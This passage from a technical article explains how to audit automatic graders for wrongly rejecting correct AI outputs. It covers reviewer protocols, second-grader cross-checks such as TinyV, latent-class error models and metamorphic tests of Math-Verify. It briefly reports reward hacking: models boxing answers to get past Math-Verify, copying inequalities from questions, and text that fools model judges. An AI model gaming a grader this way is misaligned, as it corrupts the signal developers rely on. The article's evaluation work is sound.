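*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong from outside OpenAI, describes an audit of 100 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark, done with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Weak tests were among the most common problems. In one task the tests required a wrong answer, because they came from a version of the software in which the operator "is not one of" behaved like "is one of". A commenter who had audited the full set estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity and narrow tests. This is slightly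 below the quarter that OpenAI's human review implies, but the commenter gave almost no detail about the method.

### Regrading the attempts themselves

Estimating a false-negative rate requires judging whether rollouts are correct. The company Datacurve used a model judge to do this for SWE-bench Pro and found that the tests rejected correct implementations 24% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. People did the regrading for CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and must reproduce the results and answer questions about them.

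Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering post from January 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the grading, including a checker that penalised 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent).

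In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's maintainers report the effects of two changes separately. Replacing the scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it from 78% to 95%. About two-thirds of the 53-point gain therefore came from the new scaffold and had nothing to do with false negatives.

The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval from the results, so that small variations would not count as errors. When all three runs produced exactly the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected correct answers that differed by a tiny amount. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation, and the agent had chosen one that the grader did not accept.

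The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives scores of 77.78% before manual validation and 95.5% after it. These fit 35 passes in 45 tasks and 42 passes in 44, the maintainers having removed one task whose dataset was no longer online. So the grader had rejected ten attempts, and seven of them were correct. If the 35 accepted attempts were also correct, the false-negative rate was 7 out of 42, or about 17%, while the correct share of rejects was 70%. (The maintainers mention eight regraded tasks, which is one more than the scores imply.)

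This is a single run of one model, and the people regrading it knew the grader had rejected those answers. An audit from early in training may also be a poor guide to the same grader's errors once the model has improved. When the maintainers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20%, and few of the faults were apparent. Stronger agents later solved tasks by correct methods that the maintainers had not anticipated.

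METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found far fewer wrongful rejections. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects whether they would accept code changes written by AI. The study mainly covered changes that had passed the tests, but the maintainers also reviewed 31 that had failed, across 27 tasks. They found that the grader had rejected a valid change in only one of those tasks.

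This 3.7% is closer to the share of rejects that were correct, counted by task, than to the false-negative rate METR uses it to estimate. The 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check, so they were not a random sample, and even for a random sample of 27 the Wilson interval would be 0.7% to 18%. The maintainers also judged more than whether a change worked, since they would decline untidy code. OpenAI's 59.4% doesn't contradict the METR result, because it applies to tasks chosen because o3 had trouble with them, and a submission can be wrong even when the tests are unfair.

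### A protocol for reviewers

A developer can take most of the procedure for auditing rejects from these studies, starting with a written standard of correctness. METR's maintainers and OpenAI's engineers could disagree about a working fix that ignores a project's conventions, and each be right by their own standard. For training, a sensible rule is that a rollout is correct if it meets every requirement that the task states or the surrounding code makes clear. By that rule, a SymPy solution that fixes only the described bug is correct.

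Some cases need a decision from the developer. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking problem that Opus 4.5 solved by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader failed the attempt, although the result was better for the customer. This is a false negative only if the developer wants the model to use such loopholes, and individual reviewers shouldn't have to decide that as they go.

Reviewers should also work without knowing the grader's verdict. The set they review therefore has to include accepted rollouts, which the auditor also needs to estimate p, because reviewers would know the verdict if every rollout had been rejected. METR concealed who had written each change but told the maintainers that the changes had passed an automated grader, because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual tests. This may have made them more lenient. In OpenAI's audits, every task had either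 given o3 trouble or triggered a screen, and OpenAI mentions no sound tasks mixed in for comparison. Reviewers who know that tasks were chosen this way may well expect to find faults. In the SWE-bench Pro review, OpenAI did guard against the screen's influence by having engineers form their own judgment before they saw its analysis.

Auditors can measure reviewers' own errors by planting cases whose correct verdict is already known. METR included 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and its maintainers accepted 68% of them. They rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so METR attributes part of the shortfall to subjective judgment over the last details. It then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which corrects for reviewer error on the assumption that reviewers never pass bad work. With only 47 cases, the maintainers'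 true acceptance rate for such human-written changes could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

An audit of rejected attempts also needs planted incorrect work, and all planted items should look like the other attempts under review. METR acknowledges that its maintainers might have recognised code from their own projects.

At least two people should read each rollout independently. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt; if they can't, the task needs rewriting. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had five or six engineers review each task. More reviewers are less likely to miss a fault, but they also raise more false alarms. If each of six reviewers has an independent 5% chance of finding fault with a sound task, about 26% of sound tasks will receive at least one complaint, so it was important that an additional team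 re-checked the complaints.

### When two readers disagree

Percentage agreement between readers makes an audit of rejects look more reliable than it is. Suppose two readers each judge the same 200 rejects and each call 12 correct, with only 8 in common. They agree on those 8 and on the 184 that both call incorrect, which is 96% agreement. If each had picked 12 rollouts at random, they would still agree on about 89%, because both would call nearly everything incorrect.

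Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement statistic is about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Of the 16 rollouts that at least one reader called correct, the readers agreed on eight.

Those disagreements affect the estimated false-negative rate. Take the running example of 3,000 accepted and 7,000 rejected rollouts, with p at 93%. If only the 8 undisputed rollouts are correct, w is 4% and the false-negative rate is 9.1%. If all 16 are correct, w is 8% and the rate is 16.7%. A third person therefore has to adjudicate the eight disputed rollouts, preferably after reading both explanations. OpenAI's engineers likewise passed disagreements and low-confidence cases on for further review. The auditor should keep the original verdicts, because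 the final answer doesn't show how difficult it was to reach.

For every false rejection, the reviewer should also record a reason code. METR's maintainers used codes to explain why they turned a change down, and OpenAI sorted faulty tasks in much the same way. Codes for an audit of rejects might look like this, with repairs suggested by the examples:

| Reason for the false rejection | Example | Possible repair |
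|---|---|---|
| Test requires an unstated detail | The function name `get_annotation` | Test the behaviour, or state the name in the task |
| Test covers an unrequested feature | Two extra bugs in the SymPy task | Remove those tests, or add the bugs to the description |
| Task and test contradict each other | One space in the task, two in the test | Correct whichever is wrong |
| Tolerance is too tight | 96.12 against 96.124991… | Accept reasonable rounding |
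| Environment interferes | A test that fails on another version of Python | Fix the software versions and rerun |

After a grader patch, reviewers can use the codes to tell whether the new false rejections have one cause or many. Thirty rejections with the same code may need only one fix. If they all have different causes, the patch is probably too broad.

### Reading long agent transcripts

Reading the record of an attempt is tiring, because an agent may take a hundred or more steps before it submits its work. Auriel gives a practitioner's checklist for reading these transcripts in *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, and estimates that ten take around 90 minutes. At that pace, 200 rejected attempts take 30 hours, or 60 person-hours if two people read each one. An audit would probably take longer, since the checklist is for diagnosing what went wrong, and certifying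 that a solution is correct can take more time.

Besides being long, a transcript may not show whether the work is correct. Auriel's main example is a transcript of 185 messages in which an agent tried to fix an error in a scientific data tool. The agent reported success and its own tests passed, but the official tests failed. The agent may have written tests that confirmed its own mistake, or the official tests may have been too narrow. A reader could easily accept either the agent's account or the official result. To find out which is right, the reviewer has to run the submitted code and examine what the failed tests check.

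Anthropic makes the same distinction between transcript and outcome. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Conversely, a reviewer who has read through fifty steps of mistakes may overlook that the final result is right. Reviewers should therefore judge the submitted work before they read the transcript.

Some causes of failure are hard to see in a single transcript. Anthropic lists leftover files from earlier attempts and exhausted memory among the conditions that can make several attempts fail together. Auriel suggests asking whether a person could have solved the task with the same information, and comparing at least five transcripts when a model keeps failing at the same point. An auditor can do this and still follow the statistical advice to draw one reject per problem, by using only the randomly drawn reject for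 the estimate and reading other transcripts from the same problem to understand the cause. Tasks that no rollout solves are a good place to look for such causes.

A strong attempt also makes faults in a test easier to see. Olivia Watkins, an OpenAI researcher, told Latent Space that finding a problem is much easier with a very capable agent's best solution at hand than in the abstract. She believed that the engineers in the SWE-bench Verified review could see the models' solutions. Reviewers of a weaker model's rejected attempts lack this help and may blame the model for failing a test that no reasonable solution would pass. It may help to show them a better model's attempt at the same task after they have recorded a first verdict.

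Fatigue is harder to detect. METR gave its maintainers the changes in successive waves and tested whether their verdicts became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same task again. It found no sign of either. An auditor can run a similar check by placing planted cases early and late in each reader's pile and comparing the error rates, although a small audit would reveal only a large change.

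Finally, reviewers need a way to say that they cannot tell. Anthropic recommends letting a model judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and the same option suits human reviewers who finish a long transcript without a verdict. Reporting the false-negative rate with undecided cases counted each way is more honest than making reviewers guess. Suppose that 12 of 200 rejects are correct and another 6 remain undecided after adjudication. In the running example, the false-negative rate is 13.1% if the 6 are counted as incorrect and 18.4% if they are counted as correct.

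## Cross-checking rejections with independent graders

A second automatic grader can re-check rejected rollouts much faster than people can. Xu and colleagues had language models check about 226,000 rejections, while the largest human reviews covered a few hundred or a few thousand tasks. But the second grader also makes mistakes, so the number of rejections it overturns is only a first estimate of how many were wrong.

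### The procedure

The second grader should fail for different reasons from the first. Two rule-based checkers often fail for the same reasons. For example, Xu and colleagues show a correct answer that Prime Verifier and Math-Verify both rejected because it was written differently from the reference answer. An auditor of a rule-based checker will therefore usually choose a language model as the second grader, because it can recognise the same answer in different phrasings. If the first grader is a test suite, the second could be a suite written by someone else or a model that reads the code.

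The auditor sends this grader all the rejects, or a random sample of them, and counts how many it overturns. People then check one random sample of the overturned rejections and another of the upheld ones. Let R be the number of rejects re-checked and O the number overturned. If people find that a share g of the overturned sample is correct, and a share h of the upheld sample, the correct share of rejects is

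w = [gO + h(R − O)] / R

In the running example of 7,000 rejects, suppose the second grader overturns 575. Reviewers check 70 of these and find 46 correct, which implies about 378 correct rollouts among the 575. They also check 130 of the 6,425 upheld rejections and find none correct. The estimate of w is 378 out of 7,000, or 5.4%.

Allowing for sampling error in the 70 reviews, the overturned pile holds between about 311 and 436 correct rollouts. By the 3/n rule, the upheld pile could hold up to 148 more. So w lies roughly between 4.4% and 8.3%, whereas 200 reviews of randomly drawn rejects gave a range of 3.5% to 10.2%. The range is narrower because the second grader put most of the correct work into a small pile. More than half of the remaining uncertainty comes from the upheld rejections, which an auditor may be tempted not to sample.

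### The TinyV audit

In the *TinyV* audit, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the responses and Prime Verifier graded them. Xu and colleagues kept only rejected responses that gave a final answer in the required box. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok 3 Mini then judged each of these responses, and a rejection counted as overturned only if both models judged the answer correct.

The judges overturned 87,000 of the 226,000 rejections, the 38.5% mentioned earlier. The rejections came from 95,000 problems, of which 40,000 (42.1%) had at least one rejection overturned. If the overturned rejections had been spread at random, at least 60% of the problems would have had one. They were therefore concentrated on particular problems, as one would expect if some answers are hard for the checker to parse in any form the model is likely to write.

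The paper does not give the number of accepted responses, so this share of rejects can't be converted exactly into a false-negative rate, but the other counts set a lower limit. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so Prime Verifier accepted at most about 774,000. If it accepted that many and all were correct, the false-negative rate would be 87,000 out of 861,000, or about 10%. The actual rate is higher if some of the million had no boxed answer or some accepted answers were wrong. But it could reach 38% only if the grader accepted no more than about 142,000 correct responses, which would mean that more than 600,000 others either had no boxed answer or were wrongly accepted.

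A rate somewhat above 10% would also agree with other measurements. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept on average between 86% and 93% of correct answers in mathematics, a false-negative rate of 7% to 14%. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58%.

Xu and colleagues also sorted the causes into seven classes and 31 subclasses. The examples below come from their scheme. The first three classes are the most common, in descending order, and the others are in no particular order.

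| Cause | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expression | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2,3) | (1;2;3) |
| Choice of symbols | α, β | a, b |

Some of these count as false negatives only under a lenient standard. A teacher who wanted an exact answer would mark 85.71 wrong, and 18.8 without its degree sign could mean radians. A stricter auditor would get a figure below 38.5% from the same responses. The ranking of causes also depends on the judgment of a single model, Grok 3 Mini, which assigned the classes.

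The ranking matters for repairs because a developer can fix spacing or list separators with a few more rules, but no short list of rules will cover every way to put an answer into words. That is a reason to keep a language model in the grading process after the audit, as Xu and colleagues did. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also called TinyV, on the two judges' verdicts and used it to re-check answers that the rule-based grader rejected during training. Re-checking added about 6% to the time per step. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict performed about as well, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

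### Re-checking rejections during training

A single audit covers one model at one moment. Xu and colleagues also had the language-model judges re-check the rollouts from their training runs afterward. By the end of training, the grader had wrongly rejected at least one rollout on 46.7% of the problems in one run and 50.5% in another, and false negatives made up about 20% of rollouts on average.

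Those figures probably overstate what a typical run would show, because the researchers chose problems on which models scored poorly. One requirement was that the model from the audit pass just one attempt in four. A problem can score low because it is hard or because the grader keeps rejecting correct answers, so selecting for low scores picks up both kinds of problem.

The running estimate that Cai and colleagues make during training, described earlier, uses TinyV as its second grader. They send each rejection to TinyV with a probability of 10%. At each step, they update a moving average of the false-negative rate, giving the new estimate a weight of 10% and the previous average a weight of 90%.

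The moving average is necessary because each step provides little evidence. Cai and colleagues used batches of 1,024 rollouts, eight for each of 128 problems. Suppose the grader rejects 700 of them. TinyV checks about 70 of those, and if it overturns 19, the estimate is 190 false negatives, or a false-negative rate of 37%. Chance would typically move that rate by about five percentage points in either direction. Averaging reduces the typical error to about one point but delays the response to a real change. If a patch suddenly doubled the false-negative rate, the average would reflect half of the increase after about seven steps and 90% after about 22.

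The published totals make it unclear how far to trust the estimates. Cai and colleagues report that 8.1% of all rollouts went to TinyV in one run and 9.3% in another. If TinyV saw a tenth of the rejections, the rule-based grader must have rejected about 81% and 93% of rollouts. TinyV overturned 23% of the rejections it saw in the first run and 27% in the second. The formula then gives false-negative rates of about 49% and 78%.

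Those rates are hard to believe for a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi, citing the same researchers, give a false-negative rate of 10.4% for one on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The training problems may have had answers that were much harder to parse, or the 8.1% and 9.3% may have a different denominator from the one stated. The second grader may also have overturned too many rejections. Only a human check of some overturned rejections from the run could resolve this.

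TinyV may be too lenient when it audits rejected answers, because its training data contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A borderline answer in that data had roughly even odds of being right. If only 5% of rejects are correct, a similar answer is much more likely to be wrong, and a grader tuned to even odds will pass too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

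### What a lenient judge does to the count

Model judges tend to err by accepting, and in a pile made up mostly of incorrect work this has a large effect. Gupta and Joshi, again citing Cai and colleagues, report that a language-model grader accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Suppose this judge re-checks a pile of rejects of which 10% are correct. It passes 83.8% of the correct ones and 33.6% of the others:

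0.10 × 0.838 + 0.90 × 0.336 = 0.386

The audit would estimate that 38.6% of the rejects were correct, almost four times the true share, and nearly four out of five of the judge's overturns would be wrong. The estimate would be 33.6% even if none of the rejects were correct.

The numbers in this example are invented, and their closeness to the 38.5% in the TinyV audit is a coincidence. Xu and colleagues have evidence that their judges did much better. They checked by hand a random 200 of the responses whose rejections had been overturned, and found only one that was wrong, because part of the solution was missing. If their judges had behaved like the one in the example, about 157 of the 200 would have been wrong. The Wilson interval for one error in 200 runs from 0.1% to 2.8%, so wrongly overturned rejections can hardly account for more than about one percentage point of the 38.5%.

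The check has two weaknesses. Both judges had already passed all 200 responses, so reviewers who knew this would have expected to find correct answers. The check also doesn't cover the 139,000 rejections that the judges upheld. Requiring two judges to agree makes it harder for wrong answers to pass, but it also leaves out correct answers that one of them failed to recognise. If 5% of those rejected responses were correct, the true share of rejected responses that were correct would be 41.6%. The 38.5% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least by the standard of correctness that Xu and colleagues used.

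The judges were probably accurate in part because they had the reference answer and only had to compare two short expressions. Without a reference, a judge must in effect solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without one that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably more convincing. If an auditor used such a grader late in training, it would overturn most rejections, whether or not they were correct.

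The judges also saw only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Some text can make model judges accept wrong responses. In tests that Gupta and Joshi report, a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family as one of Xu and colleagues' judges, accept 66.8% of wrong responses on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. These are older models, so an auditor should test the judge they plan to use. The risk is greatest after a patch that stops a model from fooling a model judge, because the newly rejected rollouts will be full of the text that fooled the first judge, and a second judge may accept it too.

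Giving the judge a reference answer creates a different problem, since both graders will then reject correct work whenever the reference is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database queries. Xu and colleagues' judges noticed three wrong reference answers, but a judge told to compare an answer with the reference can't be relied on to question the reference. Human reviewers of the rejections the judge upheld should therefore work out some answers themselves.

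The wording of the judges' instructions may also matter. Xu and colleagues told the judges to identify false negatives and gave them four worked examples, all with correct answers. Their manual check suggests that this did little harm, but it could lead a judge to accept too many answers when fewer of the rejected ones are correct. A safer prompt would include incorrect examples and not mention that another grader had rejected the answer.

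A lenient judge can change the decision about a patch. In the earlier example, a patch newly rejected 240 rollouts, of which 60 were correct. The judge from MATH-500 would pass about 111 of the 240, and a developer who trusted that count might abandon a patch whose rejections were mostly right. The Rogan-Gladen correction would bring the 111 back to 60, but only if the developer knew the judge's error rates on these particular rollouts. If the judge accepted 30% of the incorrect rollouts and the developer assumed 33.6%, the corrected count would be 47 instead of 60. The developer could also have people read all the rollouts the judge passed. With 111 to read, that would take roughly as much work as the original audit, but a more accurate judge would leave far fewer.

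Some judges err the other way. The strict grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepts 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejects 39.2% of correct ones, so it would report that 7.9% of responses are correct when the true share is 10%. That estimate is much closer, although the grader misses two-fifths of the correct work. When correct rollouts are rare, a low false-positive rate matters more for counting them than a low false-negative rate, and an auditor choosing between judges should compare them on material with a share of correct answers similar to that in the rollouts being audited.

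### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps less than it seems, because they tend to be wrong about the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this with nine language models and about 1,000 items whose correct labels were known. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

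The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. By the formula for clustered rollouts, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.39, or about 4.1. The nine judges therefore provide only as much information as 2.18 independent ones, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Two judges with the same correlation provide as much as about 1.4 independent ones.

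The judges in that study assigned labels such as "contradiction" to texts, and the correlation could well be different when judges compare mathematical answers. It also ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of judges. An auditor limited to two judges should therefore use a small set of labelled rollouts to find a pair that rarely err on the same items. Xu and colleagues' choice of two models from different developers was sensible for this reason, though such models may still make the same mistakes.

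More complex ways of combining votes have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report that one method, designed to allow for causes that mislead several judges at once, beat majority voting on most benchmarks. They also report that in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, combining the votes differently closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

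Latent-class models can estimate the error rates of several graders when nobody knows which items are correct. They treat correctness as a hidden property and infer it from the pattern of agreement among the graders. Dawid and Skene published one in 1979 for clinicians who record different findings about the same patient, and Hui and Walter published another in 1980 for diagnostic tests.

Both assume conditional independence, meaning that among truly correct rollouts, one grader's verdict carries no information about another's, and the same holds among truly incorrect rollouts. Under this assumption, two graders agree more often than chance only because both respond to correctness, so the amount of extra agreement shows how accurate they are.

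Suppose two judges re-check one pile of rejects. Each rollout passes both, only the first, only the second, or neither, which gives four counts. Only three of them are free to vary once the total is fixed, but there are five unknowns: the correct share of the pile and two error rates for each judge. Hui and Walter add a second pile with a different correct share. Two piles give six free counts, and if each judge has the same error rates in both, there are also six unknowns, so the equations have a solution.

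Dawid and Skene's method can work with a single set of rollouts if there are at least three graders. Three graders produce eight possible patterns of verdicts, which give seven free counts. These match the seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each grader and the share of rollouts that are correct. The usual procedure first treats the majority verdict on each rollout as the truth and calculates each grader's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each rollout is correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The equations also have a second solution, with correct and incorrect swapped, which the auditor rules out by assuming that the graders do better than chance.

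The original grader can be one of the three if the auditor runs the other two judges on accepted as well as rejected rollouts. Among rejects alone, the original grader's verdict is always the same, so it adds no information. With both kinds of rollout, the model estimates the grader's false-negative rate directly, without a separate calculation of p and w. A rule-based checker and a language model also have fairly different weaknesses, so independence is more plausible than for two language models. But they may still be given the same wrong reference answer.

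Latent-class methods overestimate judges' accuracy when the judges make the same mistakes, because they treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. In the extreme case, an auditor runs two copies of the same judge. The copies always agree, so the model estimates that both have an error rate of zero and that their count is correct.

In a more realistic case, two judges each have the error rates reported for MATH-500. They re-check two piles of rejected rollouts, one in which 10% are correct and one in which 40% are. The table shows the estimates for the first pile when the judges' errors are independent, and when they have a correlation of 0.39 within the correct rollouts and within the incorrect ones. The calculation assumes the piles are so large that sampling error is negligible.

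| Method, where the true share is 10% | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Count what one judge passes | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Count what both judges pass | 17.2% | 25.6% |
| Hui and Walter's method | 10.0% | 27.2% |

Hui and Walter's method recovers the true values from two very poor judges if their errors are independent. When the errors are correlated, it does slightly worse than requiring both judges to agree. It also estimates that each judge passes 19% of incorrect rollouts when each actually passes 34%, so the auditor would trust the judges too much.

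The method's other assumption, that error rates are the same in both piles, is also doubtful. The rates are likely to differ if rejects are divided into easy and hard problems, an obvious way to get piles with different shares of correct work, because graders often do worse on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6% in the easiest. Dividing by subject or source may be safer if the answers take similar forms. Dividing at random would not work because both piles would have the same share of correct work, so the second would add no information.

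With more graders, the auditor can partly test the assumptions. Four graders produce 15 free counts for nine unknowns, and if the model can't fit all 15 at once, at least one assumption is false. A good fit is weaker evidence, because a mistake that all four graders share looks the same as a correct verdict. To find shared mistakes, the auditor needs people to label some of the rollouts on which all the graders agree.

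## Testing a grader on answers that are correct by construction

Reviewers and model judges sometimes misjudge whether a rejected answer is right. An auditor can avoid relying on their judgment by taking a reference answer and changing only its form. For example, if the reference is 1/2, then 2/4, 0.5 and "1/2" followed by a full stop all have the same value, so a grader that rejects any of them has produced a false negative.

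The idea comes from metamorphic testing, in which testers change a program's input in a way that should have a known effect on its output. Researchers usually apply it to language models, for instance by rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes. Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* applies it to graders. If a grader rejects a "certified-equivalent" answer (a rewrite that preserves the meaning of a correct answer), that is a certified false negative. The auditor can also find certified false positives by adding 1 to the reference answer and checking whether the grader still accepts it.

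### Four graders and 307,420 verdicts

Xin started with 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 of them from the mathematics datasets GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the dataset answers, too few to test. Xin then applied 43 transformations in 14 classes, such as whitespace and punctuation, square roots, and unreduced fractions.

Two of the four graders were configurations of Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source library. One reads answers in LaTeX, the notation models usually use for mathematics, and the other reads only plain expressions such as 1/2. The third grader, from the DeepSeek-Math project, tidies both answers and compares them as text. The fourth looks for an exact match. If that fails, it compares the numbers with a tolerance of 0.01%, and if that also fails, it checks whether the answers are algebraically equivalent.

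These graders are meant to handle different forms of answer. For example, a program that only compares tidied text is not meant to recognise a set with its elements in a different order. Xin therefore drew up a contract matrix, which records the forms each grader is meant to handle, and counted a rejection as a defect only if the form was in that grader's contract. The matrix involves some judgment, and Xin published it so that others could dispute the entries.

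The table gives the results for the equivalent rewrites. The last column, calculated from Xin's counts, ignores the contracts and scores every grader on the same 31,266 rewrites.

| Grader | Rewrites in contract | Accepted, in contract | Returned a verdict, in contract | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87% |
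| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 42% |

The range from 53.8% to 95.2% comes from graders that received different sets of rewrites under the contracts, although Xin describes it as a spread "on identical inputs". On the same rewrites, the text comparison loses its lead and the plain configuration does even worse. Without the generated answers, the range becomes 57.5% to 88.3% and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the text comparison, although Xin says the ordering is preserved.

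The contract matrix helps a developer decide what to repair. If a grader rejects a form that its contract covers, it has a bug. If the form is outside the contract, the developer may need a different grader, or a prompt that tells the model which form to use. But the rollout loses its reward either way, so an estimate of the reward lost in training has to include both kinds of rejection. Counting only the bugs can leave out many rejections. The text comparison and the plain configuration each rejected all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36, and Xin's defect totals include none of these rejections.

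The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Nearly half of those disagreements involve forms that the plain configuration is not meant to read, but someone could choose that configuration without knowing this. Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to report a grader's version and extraction configuration for this reason, and cite evidence that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

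Most people may run neither configuration. Xin calls the LaTeX configuration the library's default, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default uses both extractors together. The library can read LaTeX only inside mathematical delimiters, according to the same documentation, so some rejections could come from the way a test passes the answer to the grader. A developer should put each rewrite into a complete response, in the format the model uses, and send it through the same code that grades rollouts in training.

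### Rejections and crashes

A grader can also fail to return any verdict, because it crashes or runs out of time. Xin gave each comparison five seconds in a separate process and recorded such failures separately. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the grader returned a verdict:

coverage = (accepted + rejected) / all inputs

The cascade judged 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites and accepted all of those. It could not read the rest, which included all 634 sets and every unreduced fraction, so changing its equivalence rules would not have recovered any of them.

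Coverage also matters when the test uses wrong answers. A grader that crashes on every wrong answer accepts none of them, so a careless calculation would put its false-positive rate at zero. Xin reports "not applicable" in such cases.

If the trainer converts a missing verdict into a reward of zero, a crash has the same effect on the model's reward as a rejection. The published totals imply that the cascade, which crashes, and the text comparison, which rejects, failed on almost the same answers, although Xin treats their failures as having separate causes. The text comparison rejected about 4,080 of the 31,266 rewrites, and all but about a hundred of these were among the 3,967 on which the cascade returned no verdict. A developer who used one to re-check the other would therefore recover very few correct answers.

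The wrong answers exposed a different fault in the cascade. It rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers with a reference below 10,000 but accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more, because a difference of 1 then falls within its tolerance of 0.01%. When a developer loosens a grader to recover correct work, for instance by allowing more rounding, testing it on both equivalent rewrites and off-by-one answers shows which correct answers the change recovers and whether it also admits wrong ones.

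### From rejection rates to a false-negative rate

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain configuration's in-contract failures. The LaTeX configuration, at least, could accept or reject `\frac{1}{2}` depending on whether a full stop or line break followed it. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin's breakdown points instead to whitespace and punctuation, which are much easier to fix.

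However, the 93.0% depends on what Xin chose to test. Changes to whitespace and punctuation made up half of the equivalent rewrites (15,704 of 31,266), while sets made up only 2%. The LaTeX configuration rejected both kinds at nearly the same rate (37.2% and 37.5%), so if the training data consisted mostly of problems about sets, they would account for most of the wrongful rejections.

To estimate a false-negative rate for a particular model, the auditor has to weight each form by how often the model uses it:

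false-negative rate = sum over forms of (share of correct answers in that form × rejection rate for that form)

Suppose that 8% of a model's correct answers end in stray punctuation, 2% are sets, and the grader always accepts the other 90%. With the LaTeX configuration's rates, the result is

0.08 × 37.2% + 0.02 × 37.5% = 3.7%

The same configuration rejected 20.1% of the rewrites in Xin's test. The false-negative rate on real outputs could be lower than the rate measured in the test, because a model may seldom use the forms that the grader rejects. Xin is therefore wrong to call the test's measurement a lower bound on the real rate.

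The 3.7% is less certain than it looks. Xin's 95% interval for the whitespace and punctuation class is narrow, 36.5% to 38.0%, but the class contains several different rewrites, and a grader usually treats a given rewrite the same way in every answer. The plain configuration rejected exactly half of the class, 7,852 out of 15,704, as it would if it always rejected some rewrites and always accepted the others. The false-negative rate in the example is 8.75% if the model's stray punctuation is a full stop that the grader always rejects, and 0.75% if it is an extra space that the grader ignores. The auditor should therefore calculate rejection rates for individual rewrites, and use the class average only when nothing better is available.

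A script can easily estimate the shares by counting forms among accepted rollouts, but this underrepresents the forms that the grader rejects. In the example, stray punctuation would make up 5.2% of accepted correct answers instead of 8%, and sets 1.3% instead of 2%, which would lower the estimate from 3.7% to 2.4%. Dividing each form's accepted count by its acceptance rate corrects this, unless the grader always rejects a form, leaving none to count. Counting forms among all rollouts would include those forms, but it would also include wrong answers, which may take different forms from correct ones.

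The shares will also change during training. Gupta and Joshi report that models have learned to add a box around an answer to get past Math-Verify. An estimate based on the shares at the start of training could be much too high a few hundred steps later, even if the grader hasn't changed.

### When equivalence is a matter of policy

An answer can be mathematically equivalent to the reference and still be unacceptable. If the reference is the interval (1, 2) and the model answers 1 < x < 2, Math-Verify rejects the answer by default. Hugging Face says this is deliberate, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question. Math-Verify does accept the interval when the reference is the inequality.

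Xu and colleagues count this kind of rejection as a false negative. Both positions are reasonable. An inequality is a good answer to a problem that asks for the range of a function, but it may show no work on a problem that starts from an inequality. A single setting for the whole library can't distinguish the two cases. The developer has to decide which rewrites are correct for which problems before running the test, or the test will report a deliberate safeguard as a defect.

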